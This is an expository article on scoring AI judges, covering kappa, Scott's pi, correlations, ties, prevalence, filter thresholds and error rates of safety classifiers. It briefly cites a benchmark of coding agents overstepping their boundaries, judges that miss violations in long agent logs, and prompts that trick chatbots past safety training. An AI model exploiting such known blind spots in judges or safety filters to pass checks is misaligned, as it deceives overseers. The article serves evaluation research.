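# Evaluating AI judges: single agreement scores and metrics for each use

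## What an AI judge is and how its agreement with people is scored

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other AI systems. It may be a general-purpose model following written instructions, or a reward model, which developers have trained to give each answer a numerical score. Judges became popular because human graders are slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which penalizes good answers that use different words. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers.

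A judge's output always serves a further purpose. A developer can use it to block answers flagged as harmful or to remove bad examples from a training set. An evaluator can estimate a failure rate by running the judge over ten thousand answers and reporting the share that fail. A benchmark builder can rank AI systems by their average scores. A product can generate several answers to one question and show the user the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection). A training run can use the scores as reward, so that the model learns to produce answers the judge scores highly. These are familiar uses, and *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), covers judges in evaluation, data filtering, answer selection and alignment training.

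Developers who check a judge against people usually report one number for how closely the two agree. Can a user predict from that number how well the judge will do each of the five jobs?

### What a judge receives and returns

An AI judge receives an item to judge, criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It usually returns a score for one answer, a choice between two answers, or a yes/no label, and it may add an explanation.

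*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring judge, GPT-5-Mini, to grade answers to 653 questions with images collected from Korean online communities. Each question has a checklist of one to five points. The judge marks each point as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and copies out a line of the answer as evidence. Averaging the marks within each question, and then across questions, gives each of 45 vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) one overall score.

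The order of two answers can sway a judge's choice between them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, therefore ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The effect varies by model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time.

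Yes/no labels suit questions about whether an answer has some property. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) checked chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion.

These forms are not interchangeable, even though two scores imply a choice and a threshold turns a score into a label. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, and still pick B in a direct comparison. Using only the judge's most likely score also loses information. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers separately from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each pair has a better and a worse answer. The most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs. Comparing the average scores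 under the model's probabilities picked the better answer in 72% of these tied pairs, and accuracy on the whole benchmark (with half credit for a tie) rose from 84% to 88% with the same model and prompt. An agreement score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt and its read-out, and changing any of these makes a different judge.

### Where reference labels come from

To check a judge, a developer needs reference labels, which are someone else's answers to the same questions. Experts supply them when the task takes training, and crowd workers can when it doesn't. In the data that Tang and Qu (2026) used for *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, about 20 crowd workers chose the more natural sentence in each of 348 English pairs. Some questions also have verifiable answers. JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues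 ran, has 350 items labeled for objective correctness rather than taste.

Verified answers aside, reference labels inherit the disagreements of the people who made them. Yang and colleagues had two researchers read each of 110 papers and answer four yes/no questions about it. The pairs agreed between 80% and 92% of the time, and the 80% was for a question as dull as whether the paper used automatic metrics. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions with human votes on pairs of answers, the voters were unanimous on only 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons. Wang and colleagues computed accuracy on those 1,132 alone, which presumably leaves out the hard cases. (Some disagreement isn't noise at all, because a question can have more than one defensible answer.)

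The developer has to decide which people the judge should agree with, and this choice can change the agreement score a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In one of them, the judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases and the majority of experts in 51%.

Agreement also depends on how many people's judgments are combined. Tang and Qu drew panels at random from their crowd workers and compared each panel with the majority of the remaining workers. A single worker agreed with that majority on 87% of pairs and a panel of five on 93%. An average of several people's ratings varies less than one person's rating. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its judge agreed better with the average human rating than the human raters did with each other. A claim that a judge "agrees with people as well as people agree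 with one another" therefore needs checking to see whether both agreement figures were measured against the same target.

### The scores themselves

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, and experts label the same answers.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Judge: harmless | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

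If the experts' judgments are treated as correct, prevalence is the share of answers that are harmful, 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, 60 in 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 60 in 90, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags, 30 in 900, or 3.3%.

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts agree, here (60 + 870) / 1,000, or 93%. That is only three percentage points above the 90% that a judge would score by never flagging anything.

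Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the chance agreement. In the table the judge labels 9% of items "harmful" and the experts 10%. By chance, both would label an item "harmful" 0.9% of the time and "harmless" 0.91 × 0.90 = 81.9% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.828 and kappa is (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of zero.

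Kappa is hard to interpret when the property is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occur, despite high raw agreement. The paper attributes the low values to rarity, which pushes chance agreement close to 1. This is correct, but it leaves out how few of the violations the judge found. If the judge marks a share $p$ of items as violations, the annotators a share $q$, and both together a share $a$, then $P_o - P_e = 2(a - pq)$. Kappa is therefore negative exactly when the judge flags a smaller share of the true violations than of all items. With so few violations the estimate is noisy, but a negative value still means that the judge found almost none of them in that sample.

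One should also check that percent agreement and kappa cover the same items. Norman and colleagues found that percent agreement exceeded kappa for all 21 judges, by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, and they treat the gap as a measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance. Chance correction alone probably cannot produce a gap that large. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.49. If "A", "B" and "tie" were about equally common, chance agreement would be a third and kappa would be about 0.77. The more likely cause is that their percent agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

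For numerical scores the common choice is the Pearson correlation. Let $u_i$ be the judge's score for answer $i$ minus the judge's average score, and $v_i$ the human score for that answer minus the human average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores. A judge that gives every answer exactly one point more than the experts do has a correlation of 1 and never once agrees with them. (The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores.)

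Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Among $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs; let $C$ be the number that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Evaluators mostly use tau for rankings of whole AI systems, while they more often use correlation and kappa for judgments of single answers. It's easy to forget which level a published figure refers to.

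### How developers validate judges in practice

Papers that use an AI judge often don't compare it with human ratings. Of the 679 such papers in Yang and colleagues' collection, 254 (37%) made the comparison. Another 179 had both a judge and human raters but didn't report how the two compared, although in about three quarters of these the judge and the raters had scored at least one of the same criteria. These figures are approximate because language models extracted the data, and human readers agreed with them 89% of the time on whether a paper contained such a comparison.

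When papers check an AI judge against people, they usually do it much as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does. In that paper, three judges score the laws that language models propose, and five experts labeled a sample of the same material. Kappa between judge and experts was 0.77 for memorization, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, each within the range that pairs of experts reached among themselves. The structure figure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Exact agreement on the five-level structure score was only 67%. Based on these results, the paper uses the judges to score the whole benchmark. This is a good example of the practice because it has several experts, a human baseline and one figure per criterion.

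*Beyond Third-Person Audits* uses less data, with 198 outputs from a single model, GPT-4o mini. It reports Spearman correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer is and 0.42 for how helpful it is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a judge to correlate at 0.80 or more with the human consensus. A judge that passes counts as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

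Among the studies in the healthcare review that reported each measure, agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 (median 0.83), kappa from 0.59 to 0.88, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 (median 0.69). These ranges cannot be compared with each other, because they come from different studies and measure different things.

A judge can have a high agreement score and still do badly at a particular task. Tang and Qu's judges, which chose between two sentences, matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label people rejected, while a single crowd worker caught 47%.

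*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) designs its check of an AI judge around the rates it reports. Each label behind those rates combines several of the judge's decisions, and the combination could be wrong even if most of the decisions were right, so the raters checked the final labels. Four of the six raters were people and two were language models, and the paper reports the judge's agreement with each group separately. This check is suited to estimating a rate, but a developer who wanted to use the same judge to supply a training reward would need to redo it.

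## What a single agreement score averages away

An agreement score is an average over every case in a test set. Each error lowers it, regardless of how much the error matters in use. Two judges can therefore have the same agreement score but differ in which kind of error they make, which cases they get wrong, how often they give two answers the same score, and whether they can tell a better answer from a worse one to the same prompt.

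### Misses and false alarms

Suppose experts label 1,000 chatbot answers and find 100 of them harmful. Three AI judges label the same answers, and each agrees with the experts on 900. Judge A never flags anything. Judge B flags 100 answers, but only 50 of those are harmful, so it misses the other 50 harmful ones. Judge C flags all 100 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
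|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful answers missed | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Estimated harm rate (true rate: 10%) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

A developer who looked only at percent agreement could pick any of them. As a filter, A is useless and C is the best, unless blocking 100 harmless answers is unacceptable. B's estimate of how common harmful answers are is exactly right, even though it catches only half of them, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Whether they cancel depends on the mix of answers. B flags 50% of harmful answers and 5.6% of harmless ones, so on a set where only 1% of answers are harmful, its estimate would be 6%.

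The three judges do have different kappas, but C's is higher than B's even though C's estimate of the harm rate is twice the true rate.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two real judges on 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. The stricter judge found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the more lenient one found 47 and raised 69. Percent agreement is higher for the lenient judge, at 90% against 85%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless answers that the judge does not flag. On that measure the strict judge scores higher, at 0.81 against 0.75. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher for the lenient judge, at 0.42 against 0.38 when calculated from the paper's counts.

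Collot and colleagues call the strict judge better because they want to compare violation rates between AI systems, which works best when a judge responds as differently as possible to violations and harmless answers. The lenient judge is better for reading a violation rate directly off the labels, since the 11.6% of answers it flags is closer to the true rate of 8.3% than the strict judge's 19.6%.

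A judge that gives numerical scores can also rank answers correctly while scoring them far too high or too low. A constant offset doesn't change the correlation, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, also reports the average distance between judge and human grades. It uses kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the judge and humans agree on which answers pass.

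The judge in *CliniCIRCA* (2026) counts errors in AI-written summaries of mental health records. It reports an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the human annotator upheld, so its counts are useless as error rates. But their Spearman correlation with the annotator's counts is 0.77, so the judge ranks summaries by number of errors fairly well, and the paper recommends using it only for ranking. The Pearson correlation is just 0.51, mostly because of one summary in which the judge reported 100 errors and the annotator upheld 5. Someone who saw only the Pearson correlation would underestimate how well the judge ranks summaries.

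### What chance correction repairs

Chance correction deals with Judge A. Li and colleagues note in their healthcare review that the gap between percent agreement and kappa is also useful.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with models from 2023 and 2024, shows both what the correction achieves and what its limits are. Nine language models answered the same 400 trivia questions. Thirteen judges, given the reference answers, then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Eleven of the judges were language models, and the other two were simple text-matching rules. "Exact match" accepts only an answer identical to a reference answer, and "contains" accepts any answer that includes a reference answer.

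The task was easy on purpose. Three people marked 1,200 of the answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. When a judge disagreed with people on this task, it was almost always wrong, unlike on tasks where people's tastes differ.

The paper measures agreement with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Pi uses the same formula but computes chance agreement differently. If the judge gives label $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the answers and people give it to a share $q_k$, then

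$$P_e^{\text{kappa}} = \sum_k p_k q_k \qquad\qquad P_e^{\text{pi}} = \sum_k \left(\frac{p_k + q_k}{2}\right)^2$$

Kappa takes each rater's habits as given. Pi assumes that both raters use the labels equally often, so a judge that passes many more answers than people do gets a lower score. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi because a difference in how often two raters use a label is part of what one wants to measure. In practice the two are usually close. For Judges A, B and C above, pi is −0.05, 0.44 and 0.61. (The formula for pi in the paper's appendix is actually the formula for kappa, so it isn't certain which of the two the paper computed, but this probably changes little.)

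Percent agreement barely separated the thirteen judges, since it was high for all of them except exact match and Gemma 2B, a very small model. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. The best three judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B) had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people.

Pi was also a better guide to whether a judge's scores were accurate. Judges with more than 90% agreement could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. For judges with a pi above 0.80, the paper reports differences of up to 5 points, but its table contains larger ones. Llama-3 70B marked 64% of the answers from Llama-2 13B Chat as correct, while people marked 56.5% as correct, a difference of 7.5 points.

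Pi was a poor predictor of how well the judges ranked the nine models. "Contains" had a pi of 0.64 and Mistral 7B had 0.66, far below the best judges. But their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking, compared with 0.93 for Llama-3 70B.

"Contains" scored all nine models lower than people did, by 10 to 22 points, while Mistral 7B scored them all higher, by 5 to 18 points. The two judges had almost the same pi but made opposite errors. Neither judge's errors did much harm to the ranking, because they moved all nine models' scores in the same direction. Gemma 2B, however, scored one model 17 points too high and another more than 15 points too low, and its correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.71.

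On the full set of scores, "contains" reverses one of the 36 pairs formed by the nine models, and Llama-3 70B reverses two. In one of Llama-3 70B's two pairs, the human scores differ by just two questions out of 400, so these counts don't establish that "contains" is the better ranker. It is safer to conclude that a judge with weak agreement on single answers can rank models about as well as a judge with strong agreement, at least when its errors are consistent and the models differ a lot in quality.

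Chance correction also brings a problem of its own, which is that the result depends on prevalence. Take a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, and change only how common harmful answers are:

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.875 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.875 |

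The judge behaves identically in all three rows, but as harmful answers become rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. Comparing two judges' kappas therefore makes little sense unless they come from test sets with similar proportions of harmful answers.

Kappa can turn negative, as it did for the rarest violations by coding agents. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues from court rulings, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 on the form of the summaries, although the ratings were identical in 78.6% of cases and never more than one point apart. With 28 issues and nearly all ratings in one category, the sample had too few differences to test whether the judge can detect them.

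Balanced accuracy avoids this problem but still combines two numbers into one. A judge with 80% recall and 5% false alarms has the same balanced accuracy as a judge with 95% recall and 20% false alarms, and most filters would need one and not the other. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise looking at both error rates as well. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on care for patients with a cancer of the upper throat, does this by reporting each judge's recall and the share of negatives it gets right, along with agreement, kappa, and how often it answers yes.

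### Differences between prompts and within them

Some prompts get good answers from almost any system, and others get bad answers from all of them. A judge that gives lower scores on the hard prompts will correlate with human scores even if it cannot identify the better of two answers to the same prompt.

| | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
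| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Over these four answers, the Pearson correlation between judge and human scores is about 0.95, which most developers would be happy with. But on both prompts the judge gives the higher score to the worse answer, so a product that used the judge to pick the better answer would pick the wrong one both times.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two abilities with the law of total covariance. Let $S$ be the judge's score, $O$ the reference score and $X$ the prompt. Then

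$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[S\mid X],\,E[O\mid X]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,O\mid X)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

The between-prompt term compares the prompts' average scores. In the example, judge and humans both average 0.85 on the easy prompt and 0.25 on the hard one. These averages are each 0.3 from the overall average of 0.55, so this term is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The within-prompt term compares the scores after subtracting each prompt's average. Whenever the human score is 0.05 above its prompt's average, the judge's score is 0.05 below, so this term is −0.0025. The total is 0.0875. Both sets of scores have a variance of 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925, and 0.0875 / 0.0925 is about 0.95.

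The within-prompt correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on those remainders alone. Here it is −1.

Dividing the equation by the two standard deviations gives the weight that each part has in the overall correlation. If differences between prompts make up a share $b_S$ of the variance in the judge's scores and $b_O$ of the variance in the reference scores, then

$$r = \sqrt{b_S\,b_O}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

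In the example, both shares are 97%, so the within-prompt correlation has a weight of only 0.03. The example is extreme, but the weight is still 0.22 with the shares Landesberg measured on real chatbot prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference).

A judge can get a high correlation without reading the answers. If it gave both answers to the easy prompt 0.85 and both answers to the hard prompt 0.25, its correlation with the human scores would be 0.99, higher than that of the judge in the table.

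Machine translation researchers have built scorers like this, called "sentinel" metrics, to test their evaluation methods. One of the sentinels used in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) receives only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. A sound method for evaluating metrics should rank it near the bottom. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), the work that introduced the sentinels found that pooling all translations into one correlation can make the comparison between metrics unfair.

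The alternative is to compute a correlation for each source sentence and average the results. The same scores can produce quite different correlations depending on the method, so a published figure is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say how it grouped the answers.

The between-prompt part still matters to a developer who wants to find the prompts on which a chatbot does badly, and the judge in the table would be perfect for that. The overall correlation is a poor guide only for uses that compare answers to the same prompt, such as best-of-n selection.

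### Ties

Judges that score on a coarse scale often give two answers the same score. For example, a judge that scores from 1 to 5 and gives most competent answers a 4 scores most pairs as ties. An evaluator then has to decide how to count those ties.

Take 100 pairs of answers in which people prefer one answer to the other. The judge ties 60 of the pairs and picks the better answer in 30 of the remaining 40. Its agreement on untied pairs is 75%. But a product that has to show the user one answer must break the ties somehow, and a coin flip gets only half of them right. Tie-aware agreement counts them that way, which gives (30 + 30) / 100, or 60%. In general, if $t$ is the share of pairs that the judge ties and $p_{\text{nt}}$ is its agreement on the others,

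$$p_{\text{eff}} = (1-t)\,p_{\text{nt}} + \frac{t}{2}$$

How an agreement score treats ties can decide whether a judge seems useful. Landesberg reports 67.6% agreement on untied pairs for a judge whose tie-aware agreement is 55.2%.

Leaving ties out also raises a judge's score if it calls hard pairs ties. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 50 easy pairs and 55% of 50 hard ones, for 72.5% overall. If it called every hard pair a tie, its agreement on untied pairs would rise to 90%, while its tie-aware agreement would fall to 70%.

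Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found a version of this loophole in the evaluation of translation metrics. The organizers of a yearly competition computed Kendall's tau across different systems' translations of each source sentence, then averaged the results. When a metric gives all translations of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined, and in practice the sentence drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of one strong metric to a few values. Its average correlation rose by a large margin, although the metric was no better, because the sentences with close, difficult comparisons had dropped out.

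People's ratings contain ties as well. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, expert ratings were equal for 53% of the pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A metric that gives such a pair equal scores is right, but most versions of Kendall's tau give it no credit. Suppose people count 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six translations. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its scores differ for all six pairs that people rated equal. The most common version of tau is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and a version that ignores all ties is 0.78 for the better metric and a perfect 1 for the worse one.

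Deutsch and colleagues propose measuring the share of pairs for which the metric's ranking matches people's, including pairs tied in both. This gives 93% and 60%. This measure suits cases where "no difference" is a useful answer. When a system has to choose one answer, tie-aware agreement is better, because the system has to pick at random between two answers with the same judge score.

### Where the errors fall

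A judge that makes 50 errors on 1,000 answers has 95% agreement, wherever the errors are. Suppose the answers cover ten topics, with 100 answers each. If the errors are spread evenly, the judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers in every topic. If all 50 fall on one topic, the judge is perfect on nine topics and no better than a coin flip on the tenth. As long as the total numbers of misses and false alarms are the same, kappa is the same too. (If the ten groups are AI systems instead of topics, the concentrated errors can also change which system comes out ahead.)

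Judges' errors tend to concentrate in certain kinds of answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, the judges' kappa with human annotators was 0.79 to 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 between two annotators. But the judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. A model that gives a valid but original answer is therefore about five times as likely to lose the point. A second judge would help less than one might expect, because the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because the annotators disagreed about which answers were "different but valid".

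The best judges in the trivia experiment had a similar weakness. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. For Llama-3 70B the figures were 97% and 23%. Human raters had explicit instructions to mark incomplete answers wrong. You couldn't tell from a pi of 0.87 or 0.88 that these judges accepted most incomplete answers.

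Log length can be another cause. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, most of the disagreements between judges and people came from runs with exceptionally long logs. The paper suggests that the judges lose track of what the agent has used up so far. If so, the judges are least reliable on long runs, where an agent also has the most opportunities to misbehave.

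Pooling several tasks can make raters seem more consistent than they are on some of them. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. The six models were highly consistent with one another across all the items, but much less so on the benchmarks of open-ended answers and summaries. The reason is probably the same as for easy and hard prompts. Items from different benchmarks differ a lot in their average scores, and raters can easily agree on those large differences.

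The mix of easy and hard cases also affects the score. Landesberg's data included some deliberately bad answers. The judge agreed with the reference 98.2% of the time when it compared one of these with a normal answer, and 67.6% of the time when it compared two normal answers (both figures leave out ties). Agreement across all pairs was 88.2%, which implies that about two-thirds of the untied pairs contained a deliberately bad answer. With fewer such pairs, the same judge would have scored much lower. A developer should therefore check that the test set is about as difficult as the cases the judge will meet in use.

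Recomputing a judge's agreement with one case left out at a time can show whether a few cases dominate the result. *NPCBench* does this six times for each judge because its 1,013 physician labels all come from answers about just six patient cases. If the score changes a lot when one case is left out, it reflects that case more than the judge.

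## Judges that filter answers and training data

A filter uses an AI judge to decide what to keep. In a chatbot, the judge scores each answer before the user sees it, for example by estimating the probability that the answer is harmful. The filter blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold. When a filter is used on training data, the score usually measures quality, and the filter discards whatever falls below the threshold.

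Lowering a safety filter's threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so developers have to decide how many harmless answers they are willing to block to stop one more harmful one.

### Choosing a threshold

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of harmful answers, $R$ the judge's recall and $F$ its false-alarm rate. If a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{\text{alarm}}$, the average cost per answer is

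$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-R)\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,F\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

If both errors have a weight of 1, this is the share of answers that the judge gets wrong. Percent agreement is therefore a good metric for a filter whose two errors matter equally, as long as the test set has the same share of bad answers as real use.

An agreement score can be badly misleading when misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. Judges A, B and C from the previous section all agree with experts on 900 of 1,000 answers. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, their errors add up to 1,000, 550 and 100 units. If a false alarm is instead three times as bad as a miss, and a miss counts as one unit, the totals are 100, 200 and 300. Judge A, which never flags anything, then does the least harm, so the developer would do better without a filter than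 with B or C.

The costs also determine the threshold. Suppose the judge's score $p$ is calibrated, which means that 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 really are harmful, and so on. Showing an answer then costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 implicitly treats letting a harmful answer reach a user as no worse than blocking a harmless one. If letting the harmful answer through is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1.

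Many judges' scores aren't calibrated, and those calibrated on one test set stop being calibrated when prevalence changes. A safer way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of real answers, add up the errors at each threshold, weighted by how serious they are, and use the threshold with the lowest total. Developers who can't assign those weights can instead limit one type of error, such as by capping the false-alarm rate at 1%, and pick the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

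This only works if the judge's scores vary enough to leave a choice of thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a safety judge that reasons before its verdict with one that outputs only a label. The reasoning judge's scores were practically zero or one in 99.8% of cases, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%. The label-only judge's scores were well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by 4.3 percentage points on average and by 1.5 after a simple rescaling. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can improve a judge's accuracy but hurt its recall when few false alarms are acceptable. A developer who chooses between two judges by overall accuracy could therefore end up with the worse filter.

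### Why precision depends on prevalence

Precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, matters when each flag has a cost, such as a human review or an annoyed user. It follows from recall, the false-alarm rate and prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Judge C has a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 11.1%. At 10% prevalence, its precision is 50%. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 answers would include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 harmless ones. Judge C would flag all 100 harmful answers and 1,100 of the harmless ones, so its precision would be 100 in 1,200, or about 8%.

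The same formula gives the accuracy that a rare harm demands. Dividing precision by its complement gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

At 1% prevalence, the first factor on the right is 1/99. For at least half the flags to be correct, recall must therefore be at least 99 times the false-alarm rate, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows for tools that predict violent re-arrest. Even a judge that catches every harmful answer must flag no more than about 1% of harmless ones to meet this requirement. Judge C falls short because its recall is only nine times its false-alarm rate.

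Prevalence can change a lot even for one chatbot. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four language models Chinese prompts about risky topics. The models gave unsafe answers to 1–3% of the plain prompts and 12–30% of the prompts that used tricks to get around their safety training. A judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 25% if 2% of answers were unsafe, and 80% if 20% were.

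Real traffic usually contains few harmful items, as in *Bielik Guard* (2026), which compares safety classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. These classifiers judge user prompts instead of model answers, but the arithmetic is the same. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
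| Bielik Guard | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 8% |

Three of the four classifiers correctly flagged almost the same number of prompts, but their false alarms ranged from 19 to 515. The 66 correct flags may not be for the same prompts, because annotators judged each classifier by its own definition of "unsafe". The comparison also focuses on precision and false alarms, so the classifiers may differ a lot in how much unsafe content they miss.

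The same classifiers can look very different on a test set with many harmful prompts. *Baszta* (2026), which trains another Polish classifier, uses two such sets, one 43.7% harmful and the other 100% harmful. Classifiers that flag a lot do well on these sets. On the second, false alarms are impossible, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. *Baszta* therefore warns that rankings on such sets don't carry over to real traffic, and that rankings on real traffic don't carry over to such sets.

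The order reversed in the same way for detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors looked better than a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN, until the paper calculated precision for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. The ensemble's precision would be 13% and the single detector's 57%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble finds about 6% more synthetic images than the single detector. The paper recommends setting thresholds from one's own base rate.

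### Error rates of safety judges

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four widely used safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. The last column of the table, calculated from the judges' error rates, shows what their percent agreement would be if only 1% of answers were harmful.

| Judge | Agreement on the test set | Harmful answers missed | False-alarm rate | Agreement at 1% prevalence |
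|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 12% | 88% |
| HarmBench | 83% | 12% | 22% | 78% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

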